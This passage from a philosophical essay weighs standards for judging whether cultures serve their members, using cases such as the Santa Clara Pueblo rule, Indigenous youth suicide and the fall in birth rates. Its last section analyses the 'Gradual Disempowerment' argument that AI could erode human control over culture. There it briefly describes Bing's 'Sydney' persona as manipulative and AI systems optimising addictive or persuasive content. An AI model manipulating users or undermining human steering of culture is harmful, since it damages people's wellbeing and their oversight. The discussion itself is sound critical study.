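Skenandore (2002), an Oneida writer, puts a tribe's right to define its membership above equal rights in *Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, because that right helps to maintain cultural identity. This is a good reason to let the Pueblo decide, but a much weaker defence of the particular rule, which shut out people who had lived in the culture all their lives. The rule may have conserved land or money by limiting membership, but that is a different aim from keeping a culture alive.

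*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that tribal members voted overwhelmingly that year to change the policy. Members could therefore reform it without a federal court, though the vote came more than 70 years after the Pueblo adopted it.

### Applying the principles to both cases

Not all seven philosophers discussed these cases in detail, but their principles imply roughly the following:

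| Philosopher | Exempt Amish children from school at 14? | Accept the Pueblo's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Perhaps, if high school isn't a fundamental right | Unclear |
| Habermas | Only if the children could still choose another life | No |
| Kymlicka | Probably not, since it restricts members | No, but outsiders shouldn't overrule the tribe |
| Okin | Not without asking what it does to girls | No |
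| Barry | No, the same law should bind everyone | No, governments must treat members equally |
| Kukathas | Yes | Yes, it is the tribe's decision |
| Waldron | Not merely to preserve a culture | Not merely to preserve a culture |

Taylor's position on Martinez is unclear because he lets a government weigh some kinds of uniform treatment against cultural survival, and equal treatment of women and men might be one of them. But the loss of a home and a vote is hard to call a lesser matter. His theory needs a fuller list of fundamental rights to settle the case.

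The case is also awkward for Kukathas, because freedom to leave doesn't help Audrey Martinez, who wanted to stay and belong. Her father was Navajo and she grew up at Santa Clara, which fits Waldron's view that people's lives often don't follow the boundaries groups draw.

Whether Amish culture serves its members depends in large part on whether children who leave school at 14 can later choose a different life. Kukathas's view requires this as much as Habermas's does, since a right to leave means little to somebody who can't support herself outside. High retention rates alone don't show that the Amish have this choice.

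### Youth suicide in British Columbia

If losing a culture harms people badly enough, its survival might deserve heavy weight even for someone who cares only about individuals. The best-known evidence is a 1998 study by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde of First Nations, as most of Canada's Indigenous communities are called. They thought that young people need to see themselves as the same person over time to care about their own future, and that this is harder when their community has lost its connection with its past.

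One study compared youth suicide rates across 196 communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. It checked each community for six markers of what it called cultural continuity: a land claim, self-government, and some control over schools, health services, police and fire services, and cultural facilities.

Communities with none of the markers had 137.5 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, and those with all six had none. The rate was 18.2 in communities with self-government and 121.0 in those without it, the largest difference for any marker. Over half of the communities had no youth suicides in those years, so suicide was not a general feature of Indigenous life in the province.

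The communities are small, so their rates are unstable. One death in five years among 100 young people gives an annual rate of 200 per 100,000. Even a group of communities with 500 young people and a true annual rate of 100 per 100,000 would have about an 8% chance of recording no deaths in five years. The zero rate is therefore less convincing than the broad fall in rates as the number of markers rises.

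A more serious problem is that communities weren't assigned these markers at random. A community with less poverty, less violence or better leaders may find it easier to win self-government and may also have fewer suicides. The comparison is also between whole communities, so it doesn't show whether the young people who died were the ones least connected to their culture.

Chandler and Lalonde found a similar pattern in data from 1993 to 2000. They added two markers, control over child welfare services and a strong presence of women in local government, and both were associated with lower suicide rates. Finding the pattern again makes a fluke less likely but doesn't remove the confounding.

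The markers also may not measure culture. A community that runs its own fire service has more control over its affairs, but it may have lost its language and rituals long ago. In 2007, Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde looked at language instead. In communities where more than half of the people could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language, the youth suicide rate was 13 per 100,000, compared with 97 in the others. Only 16 communities had that many speakers, so one or two more deaths would have raised their rate considerably.

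Richard Oster and colleagues also reported in 2014 that First Nations in Alberta in which more people knew the traditional language had less diabetes, even after adjustment for socio-economic conditions. Together, the studies make it plausible that a community's control over its own life, and perhaps its language, protects its members, though nobody has shown how much of the difference either one causes.

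Even if the whole effect is real, it supports only some of the measures people defend in the name of survival. Land claims, clinics and local schools are mostly what Kymlicka calls external protections. None of the six markers requires a community to keep teenagers out of school or treat women's children differently from men's.

### Whether survival counts in itself

An example from Appiah helps test whether people value a culture's survival for its own sake. Suppose Canada paid a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. The culture would survive, but Quebeckers would hardly feel they had got what they wanted, because they want their own descendants to carry it on. Their wish deserves weight because living people hold it about their families and community, and it should be weighed alongside the wishes of members who would rather do something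 else.

The example leaves open whether cultures have value of their own. Someone could still think the world would be poorer without spoken French. But that would be a reason to preserve French even if it did its speakers no good, so it can't show that a culture serves the people who carry it. In judging whether a culture serves them, its survival counts only through what it does for people. Taylor comes closest to denying this, and even he defends survival mainly as something the members of distinct societies aspire to.

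Two cultures can therefore disappear equally completely, yet one loss can be far worse than the other. If Quebeckers took up English over a century because they preferred it, some grandparents would grieve, but their grandchildren might live as well as anyone. From the nineteenth century, Canada's government and churches put Indigenous children in boarding schools, often by force, and punished them for speaking their languages. Many of those children lost their parents' culture without gaining a secure place in any other.

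## Worked example: the worldwide fall in birth rates

A culture can also disappear because the people who carry it have too few children, even if nobody suppresses or abandons it. Birth rates have fallen in almost every society as part of the demographic transition, the historical move from high death and birth rates to low ones. Whether this fall has served people depends on the standard used, and by some standards the answer differs between its early and later stages.

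The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* puts the world rate at about 5.3 in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026. Mexico's rate fell from about seven in 1970 to around two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

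The drop from seven to two transformed the lives of Mexican mothers. The drop from two to 1.6 was much smaller, but it took the country below replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the one before. The replacement level is roughly

(1 + s) / ℓ

where s is the number of boys born for each girl and ℓ is the share of girls who live to the usual age of childbearing. With s = 1.05 and ℓ = 0.98, as in a rich country, it is 2.09. With s = 1.07 and ℓ = 0.94, it is 2.20.

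An observer judging the fall in birth rates needs two comparisons. She can compare the early fall with a world where women go on having about six children while medicine keeps most of them alive, and the later fall with a society that stays at about two children per woman. The first alternative could not have lasted long. With six children per woman and today's low death rates, each generation would be almost three times as large as the last, and 8 billion people would become about 190 billion in three generations.

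### How low fertility is now

South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world, and 0.75 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. It rose to 0.799 in 2025, according to KOSIS, the government's statistical database. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range* reports the statistics ministry's figure of 0.90 for the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.81 a year earlier. The ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes towards having children. Deaths still exceeded births by almost 16,000 in that quarter.

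Part of South Korea's low rate is due to timing. When women put off having children, births drop for some years even if they eventually have just as many. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* reports that between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 among those aged 25 to 29 and rose from 42.3 to 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed correcting for delay by dividing the rate by 1 minus the yearly rise in the average age at birth. That age rose by 0.2 years in 2025, so the corrected rate is about 0.8 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.0. This figure is rough, because the full method treats first, second and later births separately, but it suggests that timing explains a small part of the gap between South Korea and replacement.

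Other countries' experience suggests that the recent rise may not last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose rates had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2, largely because the trend toward later births slowed. In 32 of those 40, it has since fallen below 1.5 again.

Whether the whole world is below replacement is less certain. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that it probably is, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the United Nations projected a fertility rate of 2.23 for 2026, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick calculate that it is at most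 2.19, against a world replacement level of about 2.20. They acknowledge that a gap this small is within measurement error.

The UN figure is probably too high. The UN's latest projections date from 2024, and Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than projected. The UN projected about 1,046,000 births in Türkiye in 2026, but the country registered only 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. Many poor countries keep incomplete records of births, though. Fernández-Villaverde had already estimated in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) that global fertility fell below the replacement rate in 2023. Global fertility is clearly falling, but the date it fell below replacement is uncertain.

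World population will keep growing for decades because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

### What small families do to fitness

Some evolutionary researchers have suggested that people who have fewer children might eventually have more descendants. Parents of two can give each child more schooling and money than parents of six, and that advantage might pass down the generations.

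*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this on 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. The study linked them to all their registered descendants up to 2009 and compared people from small and large families, adjusting for the parents' social position, the mother's age and several other characteristics.

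People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. Their incomes were a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These gains were largest in already well-off families. They lasted two more generations but faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the parents' children and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

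Small families had no matching advantage in reproduction. Their grandchildren and great-grandchildren were no more likely to survive or marry, and had no more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the study. They added up the future children each living descendant could expect, weighted by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from that person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild). This total rose in a straight line with the number of children the person had. It did not flatten or fall among people with many children, as it would have if moderate families maximised fitness. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximised their fitness.

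This is strong evidence against the investment theory in a modern welfare state, though it comes from one generation in one part of Sweden. The researchers couldn't assign family sizes at random, and they estimated fitness by assuming that 2009 birth and death rates would continue. In a country without free schools and clinics, children from large families might fare worse.

Having children early gives a growing line more descendants but a shrinking line fewer. If each woman raises 0.75 daughters on average, then after 120 years she has 0.24 descendants in the female line if generations last 24 years, and 0.32 if they last 30. Goodman and colleagues point out that early childbearing may just bring a lineage below replacement to extinction sooner.

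The verdict on the early fall in birth rates is less certain. In some traditional societies, children in very large families compete for food and land, so parents with fewer children may have as many surviving grandchildren. Once nearly all children survive, the advantage of a smaller family largely disappears, and a woman with six children will usually leave more descendants than a woman with two.

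### Why the verdict depends on the level

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compares twelve evolutionary hypotheses about low fertility and records whether each one treats it as adaptive. Eight treat it as not adaptive, three treat it as adaptive, and one gives different answers for individuals and groups. Six of the twelve show the range:

| Hypothesis | Why people have fewer children | Level | Adaptive? |
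|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lag | Contraception separates sex from reproduction, and natural selection hasn't caught up | Individual | No |
| Embodied capital | Jobs reward education, so parents invest more and more in each child | Individual | No |
| Risk compensation | Parents have extra children when many may die, and fewer when death rates fall | Individual | Yes |
| Social mobility | Parents concentrate wealth on a few children so that the family doesn't sink | Family | Yes |
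| Prestige-biased copying | People copy those with high status, who gave up children to keep their positions | Individual | No |
| Cultural group selection | Groups compete for development, resources and immigrants | Group | No for individuals, yes for the group |

Under the last hypothesis, low fertility could reduce its carriers' fitness but benefit their group. If small families help a country grow rich, the country can attract immigrants and imitators, so its way of life can spread even as its original families dwindle. Anyone asking whether low fertility is adaptive therefore has to specify whether they mean for the carriers or for the group.

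Each "yes" in the table is a prediction that has done badly so far. Colleran notes that nobody had found low-fertility families turning their economic advantage into more descendants. Theorists have also found it extremely difficult to build models in which lineages that have few children late in life outlast those that have many children early.

Several of the hypotheses may be true at once, because a fall in fertility may start, spread and persist for different reasons. Falling child mortality might lead some couples to have fewer children, and others might then copy them, particularly if the first couples are teachers or officials. Such copying is a case of learning from people other than parents, which helps disadvantageous customs spread in the earlier model. Colleran also lists the hypothesis that people who move away from their relatives hear less encouragement to have children.

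Many economists and demographers explain the early fall by lower child mortality, schooling, contraception and the rising cost of bringing up a child. The later fall is harder to explain, because it has gone furthest in some countries that aren't rich. Thailand's rate was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, smartphones and changing norms, and find that none of them fits the worldwide pattern. They suggest instead that modern life in general makes it hard to raise a third child and easy to have none. Long education, demanding careers and high expectations of what parents should do for each child are all part of this.

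Because people can only have a whole number of children, fairly ordinary changes can have a large effect. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, for an average of 1.8. If 15 of the women with three children, 20 of those with two and 15 of those with one had each had just one fewer, the average would be 1.3.

But "modernity" is a very broad cause, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick admit they are speculating. It is hard to think of a modern country that could serve as a comparison. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, and its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. That suggests money alone is not enough, but nobody knows how low the rate would have been without it.

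### Whether people are happier with fewer children

The best evidence on subjective well-being compares parents with childless people and large families with small ones. Rachel Margolis and Mikko Myrskylä made these comparisons in 2011 using surveys from 86 countries. Among adults under 30, people with more children were less happy. The difference faded with age and reversed after 40, when people with children were happier than those without. Older parents' advantage in happiness was largest in countries where old people depend on their families, and young parents' disadvantage was smallest where governments gave families the most support.

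Public policy may also explain much of the variation among rich countries. Jennifer Glass and colleagues compared 22 of them in 2016 and found that parents in the United States were considerably less happy than childless people. In countries where the state provided paid leave and subsidised childcare, the gap was smaller, and in some of them parents were happier than childless people.

Such comparisons can mislead because happier people may find it easier to marry and have children. Following the same people over time removes some of this problem. Myrskylä and Margolis used British and German surveys that did this, and found that happiness rose around the birth of a first or second child and then returned to roughly its earlier level, but did not rise around the birth of a third.

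If that pattern is general, parents who had two children instead of six probably lost little happiness and may have gained some while they were young. The clearest exception is old people with no pension, who might have been happier with more children to look after them. But British and German parents in recent decades are a poor guide to Mexican farmers in 1970, and few people asked farmers then how happy they were.

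The later fall is even harder to judge by this standard. A woman who never wanted children and a woman who couldn't find a partner to have them with lower the birth rate by the same amount. The first may be as happy as any mother, but the second has missed something she wanted. Surveys that group them together as "childless" can find no difference in happiness between them and parents, even if some of the women are very unhappy about not having children.

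### Health, schooling and work

By the capability standard, the early fall looks like one of the great improvements in women's lives. Each pregnancy carries some risk of death, so having fewer lowers a woman's lifetime risk. According to United Nations agencies, almost 1,000 women died for every 100,000 live births in Nigeria in 2023. At that rate, a woman has about a 6% chance of dying from pregnancy or childbirth if she gives birth six times, and about a 2% chance if she gives birth twice. In a rich country with 10 deaths per 100,000 births, going from two births to one lowers the risk only from 0.02% to 0.01%.

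In 1977, health workers began visiting women at home in about half the villages of Matlab, the district of Bangladesh where Field and Ambrus studied early marriage. They offered contraception, and later other care for mothers and children. Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found that fertility in these villages fell to about 15% below that in the others. Over the next two decades, the women's health and earnings improved, and so did their children's health and schooling. The villages were similar beforehand, so the programme probably caused much of the difference. But it offered vaccinations as well as contraception, so smaller families can't explain all of the improvement.

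Family size may matter less for schooling than the Swedish figures suggest. In 2005, Sandra Black and colleagues studied the population of Norway and found that children from large families got less education. When they took account of birth order, most of the difference disappeared, because younger siblings did worse than older ones even in small families. This result doesn't rule out a larger effect in countries where parents pay school fees.

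Mothers of large families also have less time for paid work. Joshua Angrist and William Evans measured this in the United States with another natural experiment. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to try for a third child than parents of one of each, and sex is a matter of chance. In data from 1980 and 1990, having a third child made mothers roughly 10 percentage points less likely to work for pay. Daniel Aaronson and colleagues later applied similar methods to many countries and two centuries of data. They found a much larger effect in rich economies than in poor ones, where it was small and women often work on a farm or at home with their children nearby. So the early fall in birth rates may have done more for women's health than for their employment.

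The verdict on the later fall depends on whether people could have had more children if they had wanted to. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes choice in matters of reproduction, which covers being able to have a child as well as being able to avoid it. A lawyer who decides against a child because she prefers her present life is using that capability, but she lacks it if she decides against a child because her firm dismisses women who take leave. The statistics count her as childless in either case, so they don't show whether she had the choice.

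Low fertility can also reduce capabilities later by leaving fewer workers for each old person. South Korea's public pension fund, with about a trillion dollars in assets, is on course to run out by 2071. Old people may then get less care, or workers may have to pay more for it. A country can soften the effect by raising the retirement age or admitting more immigrants, so population ageing needn't leave people much poorer. But it makes those choices harder to avoid.

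### Whether people have the families they want

For reflective endorsement, the easiest evidence to collect is a comparison of how many children people want and how many they have.

In a 2024 South Korean government survey, people's ideal number of children averaged 1.89, according to The Straits Times. That is more than twice the country's fertility rate. Even after correcting for delayed births, the rate is 1.0 children per woman, almost one child below that ideal. Many Koreans are apparently having fewer children than they say they want.

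People who describe an ideal may be imagining a life with more money, a bigger flat and a helpful spouse, so their answer doesn't predict what they would do if only one of these things changed. Some may also give a number because it sounds respectable. The ideal is also below replacement, so if every Korean woman had 1.89 children, each generation would still be about 10% smaller than the last.

The United Nations Population Fund and the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries for a 2025 report, *The Real Fertility Crisis*. About one in five people of reproductive age did not expect to have the number of children they wanted. Money had limited or would limit family size for 39% of respondents, ranging from 19% in Sweden to 58% in South Korea. But a third of respondents said that they or their partner had had an unintended pregnancy. So although fertility is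 low in most of these countries, some people have more children than they want, while others have fewer.

In high-fertility countries, people generally want large families. The economist Lant Pritchett showed in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. Women with six children often said they wanted roughly six, but this may be weaker evidence against the early fall in birth rates than it seems. A mother may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that she didn't want her youngest. If children are her only security in old age and she has never met a woman who stopped at two, her preference may well be adaptive, meaning that it was shaped by her lack of options. When women in country after country gained schooling, contraception and better odds that their children would live, they chose smaller families, as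 we would expect if many of the earlier preferences had depended on a lack of options.

The fall in birth rates fails the test where governments forced it. Indian officials sterilised millions of people during the Emergency of 1975–1977, many of them under threat of losing wages or services. China limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015, and officials enforced the limit with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Some of the people affected might have wanted small families anyway, but their compliance isn't evidence that they did.

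The same check for adaptive preferences applies to the later fall. A young couple in Seoul may say they want no children because they have given up on affording a home large enough for a family. An observer could test this by checking whether couples who win cheap housing in a public lottery later have more children and are glad they did.

Couples can also be content with their own choice but unhappy with the combined result of everyone's choices. One couple's decision has almost no effect on the size of the next generation, just as one family's choice of school has almost no effect on a language. Korean parents of one child might prefer to live in a country where most people had two, even if they don't want a second child themselves. A survey about ideal family size doesn't measure this preference.

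### Which groups shrink and which grow

South Korea's government projects that the population will fall from 51.8 million to 36.2 million by 2072. That is about as many people as lived there in the late 1970s, so the nation is in no danger of disappearing this century, but nearly half of the population would be over 65. If fertility then stayed at 0.8 children per woman and there were no immigration, each generation would be 38% as large as the last, and after three generations there would be about 6% as many births as today.

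Small communities have much less time. A village in Japan or Korea can lose its school within a few years of losing its young women, which gives young parents another reason to live elsewhere. People who leave usually carry on most of their culture in the city. But a small language or a local religion may not survive if its last speakers or believers scatter.

Some religious minorities are growing fast. Their growth depends on how many children their members raise and how many of those children stay. If women in a group average six surviving children, the group grows as long as more than about 35% of those children remain members. At that birth rate, a group that makes up 0.5% of a population and keeps 85% of its children would become the majority in the fifth generation if everyone else had 1.5 children per woman, even if everyone who left the group joined the rest of the population.

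Israel may be the best place to watch this happen. In 2017 its Central Bureau of Statistics projected that ultra-Orthodox Jews would grow from about 11% of the population in 2015 to 32% in 2065. Hanson's forecast about the Amish relies on the same process.

Long-range projections like these assume that the group will keep having large families and keep most of its children in the group, but both could change as it grows. Mexican women had seven children each in 1970, and few people then would have predicted a fall to 1.6. A minority that makes up 1% of a country can trade with the other 99% and rely on their hospitals, but it can't live that way once it is half the population. It may have to train its own doctors and engineers, which would require the long schooling that goes with small families elsewhere.

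### People who will never be born

Counting future people as beneficiaries can change the verdict more than changing the standard does. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that an enormous number of future people would never be born, even without a plague or war, if people kept having families of the size now normal for most of humanity for a few centuries.

A simple sum gives an idea of the scale. At the present rate of about 132.5 million births a year, roughly 4 billion people are born in 30 years. If each generation is r times as large as the one before, where r is less than 1, the number of people born from now on is

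4 billion / (1 − r)

With 1.8 children per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, r is 0.86 and the total is 28 billion. With 1.6 children it is about 17 billion, and with 1.3 it is between 10 and 11 billion. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that around 117 billion people have been born so far. So if fertility settled permanently at 1.6, most of the people who will ever live would already have been born. At replacement, another 4 billion people would be born every 30 years for as long as humanity lasted.

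Spears and Geruso develop the argument in their book *After the Spike* (2025). The title refers to a graph on which world population shoots up and then falls just as steeply. They would prefer population to level off. They argue that more people produce more discoveries, which everyone can share, and that it is good in itself for people with good lives to exist. They reject any attempt to push women into having children, and admit that nobody has yet shown how a society can bring its birth rate back to replacement level and keep it there.

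Many people welcome a smaller population for the sake of the environment. Spears, Geruso and their colleagues reply that depopulation would come too late to do much for the climate. They compared a shrinking world with one that kept growing for two more centuries and found that temperatures in 2200 differed by less than 0.1°C, because most of the warming depends on what people emit in the next few decades. This is a good reply about climate if countries do cut their emissions, but it doesn't cover forests, wild animals or farm animals, which could all be better off with fewer people.

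Another objection is that the population won't keep shrinking. Children of large families tend to have more children, so people from high-fertility families make up a growing share of each generation. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that this would raise fertility again. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, answered in 2022 that it would do so only if children resembled their parents in family size much more closely than they do now. Parents have partly passed on their family size throughout the demographic transition, and fertility has still fallen. But over a few centuries, one group that has large families and keeps most of its children as members is enough to change the result.

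The claim about discoveries is plausible, but it doesn't settle how many people there should be. Hundreds of millions of children alive today get too little schooling to become scientists, so teaching them well could lead to more discoveries for decades without any extra births. Once everyone has a good education, better schooling will no longer be an alternative to more births.

The deepest disagreement is about whether it is a loss if people never exist, and it divides the total view from the average and person-affecting views. *After the Spike* is persuasive about how small the future population could become. Its case that extra happy lives make the world better is less persuasive to readers who don't already think so.

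The standards conflict less over the early fall in birth rates. Population could not have gone on tripling every generation, so births had to fall or deaths had to rise. Even someone who wants as many good lives as possible has reason to prefer fewer births to more deaths.

### The verdicts

| Standard | Main evidence | Early fall, from about six children to two | Later fall, below replacement | Confidence |
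|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Swedish families over four generations (Goodman and colleagues); review of hypotheses (Colleran) | Mostly bad for individuals once nearly all children survive | Bad for individuals; possibly good for groups that attract migrants and imitators | Moderate for the early fall, high for individuals in the later one |
| Subjective well-being | Surveys of parents and childless people | Probably neutral or slightly good | Unclear on average; bad for people who wanted children and have none | Low |
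| Capabilities | Deaths in childbirth; Matlab; mothers' employment | Very good, especially for women's health | Mixed, because it includes both free choices and obstacles to having children | High for the early fall, low for the later one |
| Reflective endorsement | Ideal and actual family size; choices people made when their options widened | Good where couples chose it, bad where governments forced it | Partly bad, since many people have fewer children than they want | Moderate |
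| Group survival | Population projections; growth of religious minorities | No threat to most groups | A threat to small communities soon and to nations only over centuries; strict minorities gain | Moderate to 2072, low after that |
| Any of these, counting future people | Long-run projections; theories of population ethics | Good, because rapid growth could not continue | Very bad on the total view; neutral or good on some others | Low |

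## Which standard the worries about AI and culture use

Nobody planned the fall in birth rates, but it resulted from people's choices. Some researchers worry that human choices will have much less influence on future cultural change, because AI systems will create and spread a large share of culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, government and culture, without any AI system seizing power, because AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another.

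### Why human hosts mattered

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture much as Boyd and Richerson do, as a set of variants that compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help people. Others exploit psychological weaknesses or depend on coercion. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues think culture has been loosely tied to human benefit, because every variant has so far needed human carriers, which they call "hosts". Useful variants often spread further because the communities that held them did well. Very harmful ones tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others, which limited the damage they could do.

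The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spreads, but people still had to create the books and videos and want to read or watch them. AI could take over these roles. If AI systems write the songs, decide who hears them and exchange ideas with each other, a cultural variant might spread because machines can easily process and reproduce it, whatever its effect on people.

Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. Sydney is also a weak example of culture that doesn't need people, since it spread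 largely through people's fascination with it.

A simple model shows how much difference machine teachers could make. Suppose a harmful custom is losing ground among people, so that the share who hold it, p, shrinks by a factor g in each generation. If people learn a share q of their customs from machines, and a share m of what the machines teach on the subject favours this custom, the next generation's share is

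(1 − q)gp + qm

With g = 0.8 and no machines, the custom dies out. Adding machines with q = 0.3 and m = 0.5 makes it settle at about 34% of the population. Even if nobody learned it from another person (g = 0), 15% would hold it.

In the model, m is fixed at 0.5 no matter how badly the custom's carriers fare. Companies now train AI on human-written text and sell the AI to customers who can stop paying, so m would probably fall if the harm were obvious. The argument is therefore stronger for a future in which AI systems also make up much of the audience.

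Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems could quickly test huge numbers of cultural variants on people, as companies already test different versions of a web page. The systems could find more addictive entertainment or more persuasive conspiracy theories before anyone learns to resist them. This could happen even if every variant still needed people to carry it.

### How well culture served people before AI

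Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people at present. Critics object, with some justification, that the paper asserts this without arguing for it. A footnote defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and adds that the claim doesn't mean the systems are ethical or just. The paper also mentions ideologies that drove people to murder, suicide and genocide.

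Edgerton's cases and the slowness of selection between groups are also evidence that the protection was weak. Such selection would typically take centuries to make a helpful custom common, and a custom that destroys its community stops spreading only after it has ruined the people who followed it.

The argument still works with a weaker premise, that culture's dependence on people has given them some protection, however poor. This is plausible, because a custom that quickly killed all its carriers could hardly spread when it had no other way to reach new ones. But the less protection people had, the less they stand to lose. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much protection there was, so they identify a way for culture to get worse but don't show how much worse it would get.

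### The standards in the argument

It isn't obvious which standard they would use to decide that culture had got worse. Their wording suggests several:

| What they write about | Closest standard |
|---|---|
| Harmful variants that disappear when their host communities fail | Group survival |
| Useful variants that aid "survival and flourishing" | Group survival, with well-being or a list of goods |
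| Systems that satisfy what humans want | Endorsement, but without the reflection |
| Effects on "human welfare" | Unspecified |
| A possible rise in "maladaptive cultural drift" | Fitness, if they mean what biologists mean |
| People who are "less able to steer" culture | None of the five main standards |

"Maladaptive" here probably means harmful in general, not maladaptive in the biologists' sense, because the word comes just after a mention of hyper-engaging content, harmful ideologies and self-destructive practices. Hanson, by contrast, uses it for habits that reduce the number of descendants.

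The original paper's abstract says institutions are implicitly aligned with "human interests". *Position*, a conference version (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), says "human preferences" instead. The original abstract also mentions preferences in another sentence, so Kulveit and colleagues may treat the two words as interchangeable. But preferences and interests can differ, as when a thirsty person wants to drink from a poisoned glass even though it is in their interest not to.

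The difference matters more for culture than for most things because culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues grant in another footnote to the original paper. The modern Western ideal of individual freedom, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier peoples. Suppose AI companions gradually led people to prefer machines to friends. A culture with plenty of machines and few friends would then give people what they wanted, so it would be well aligned by the paper's definition.

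They answer that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This is true, but it requires a standard of welfare that doesn't just follow people's preferences, and they don't provide one. Nussbaum's list would work, since it includes living with and for others, but they would then have to defend it.

The choice of standard matters little in the most extreme scenario, in which culture mainly serves AI systems and treats people as a resource, because such a culture fails nearly every standard. The choice matters more in the milder scenario, where people may be content.

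### Human control as a further standard

In the milder scenario, AI systems produce most of the entertainment, news and lessons, and many people have AI advisers, therapists and romantic partners. Human culture may flourish more than ever but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have more elaborate art, wider audiences and closer ties between tribes than before, yet are marginal within modern states.

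They call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but object that people would be far less able to steer how culture develops. This amounts to a sixth standard, human control, by which a culture serves the people who carry it only if they can change its course.

Human control differs from reflective endorsement. The subjects of a wise king may approve of all his laws without being able to change any of them, and free citizens may together produce a result that none of them likes. Human control concerns what people can do collectively, so it also differs from the item on Nussbaum's list called control over one's environment, which concerns what each person can do, such as vote or own property.

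How much people stand to lose depends on what the standard means by control. Control can mean influence, where human decisions produce the outcome, or it can mean deliberate steering. Human decisions produced the fall in birth rates, for example, but nobody steered it. AI could take away a great deal of influence, but not much steering if people have seldom managed to steer their cultures.

Anyone who requires human control must also say which humans should have it. Spartan citizens controlled Sparta's institutions without giving the helots a say. If a few executives decided what all AI systems teach, humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that AI may concentrate power in a small group, and treat the transfer of power to AI systems as a further danger. Whether executives or AI systems decide may make little difference to people who have no say in either case.

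### Whether control matters in itself

Kulveit and colleagues support two views of why control matters. In the chapter on the economy, they write that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be "an enormous loss of human potential", even if the quality of life didn't fall. In the chapter on culture, they value control mainly because it limits harmful content and ideologies.

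David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, defended human control in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Duvenaud thinks that what is good depends on what people value, so people should stay in charge and decide for themselves. If they concluded that a radically different future would be wonderful, they could choose to create it. He thinks it would be very strange if people lost power or died out and the result happened to be something they would have endorsed.

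Wiblin objected that some things may be good whatever people think of them, and that the preferences of AI systems may also count if those systems are conscious. A future that people didn't control could then still be good. Duvenaud agreed this was possible in principle but called it a "weird corner case".

In his argument, control matters as a safeguard, because it helps people get a future they would approve of. The argument is good if lost control would be hard to regain. Suppose a healthy culture has a 5% chance of turning harmful in each generation. If people can repair the damage in the next generation, the culture is harmful only about 5% of the time. If they can't repair it at all, the culture has a 64% chance of turning harmful within 20 generations. People could reasonably accept somewhat worse entertainment or slower growth to avoid that.

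The safeguard works only if people notice the harm and use their power well. The people of the southern African kingdom who killed their cattle controlled their herds, and the officials in China who forced women to have abortions were exercising human control over the birth rate. The Fore could have stopped eating their dead at any time, but they didn't know that the custom was killing them.

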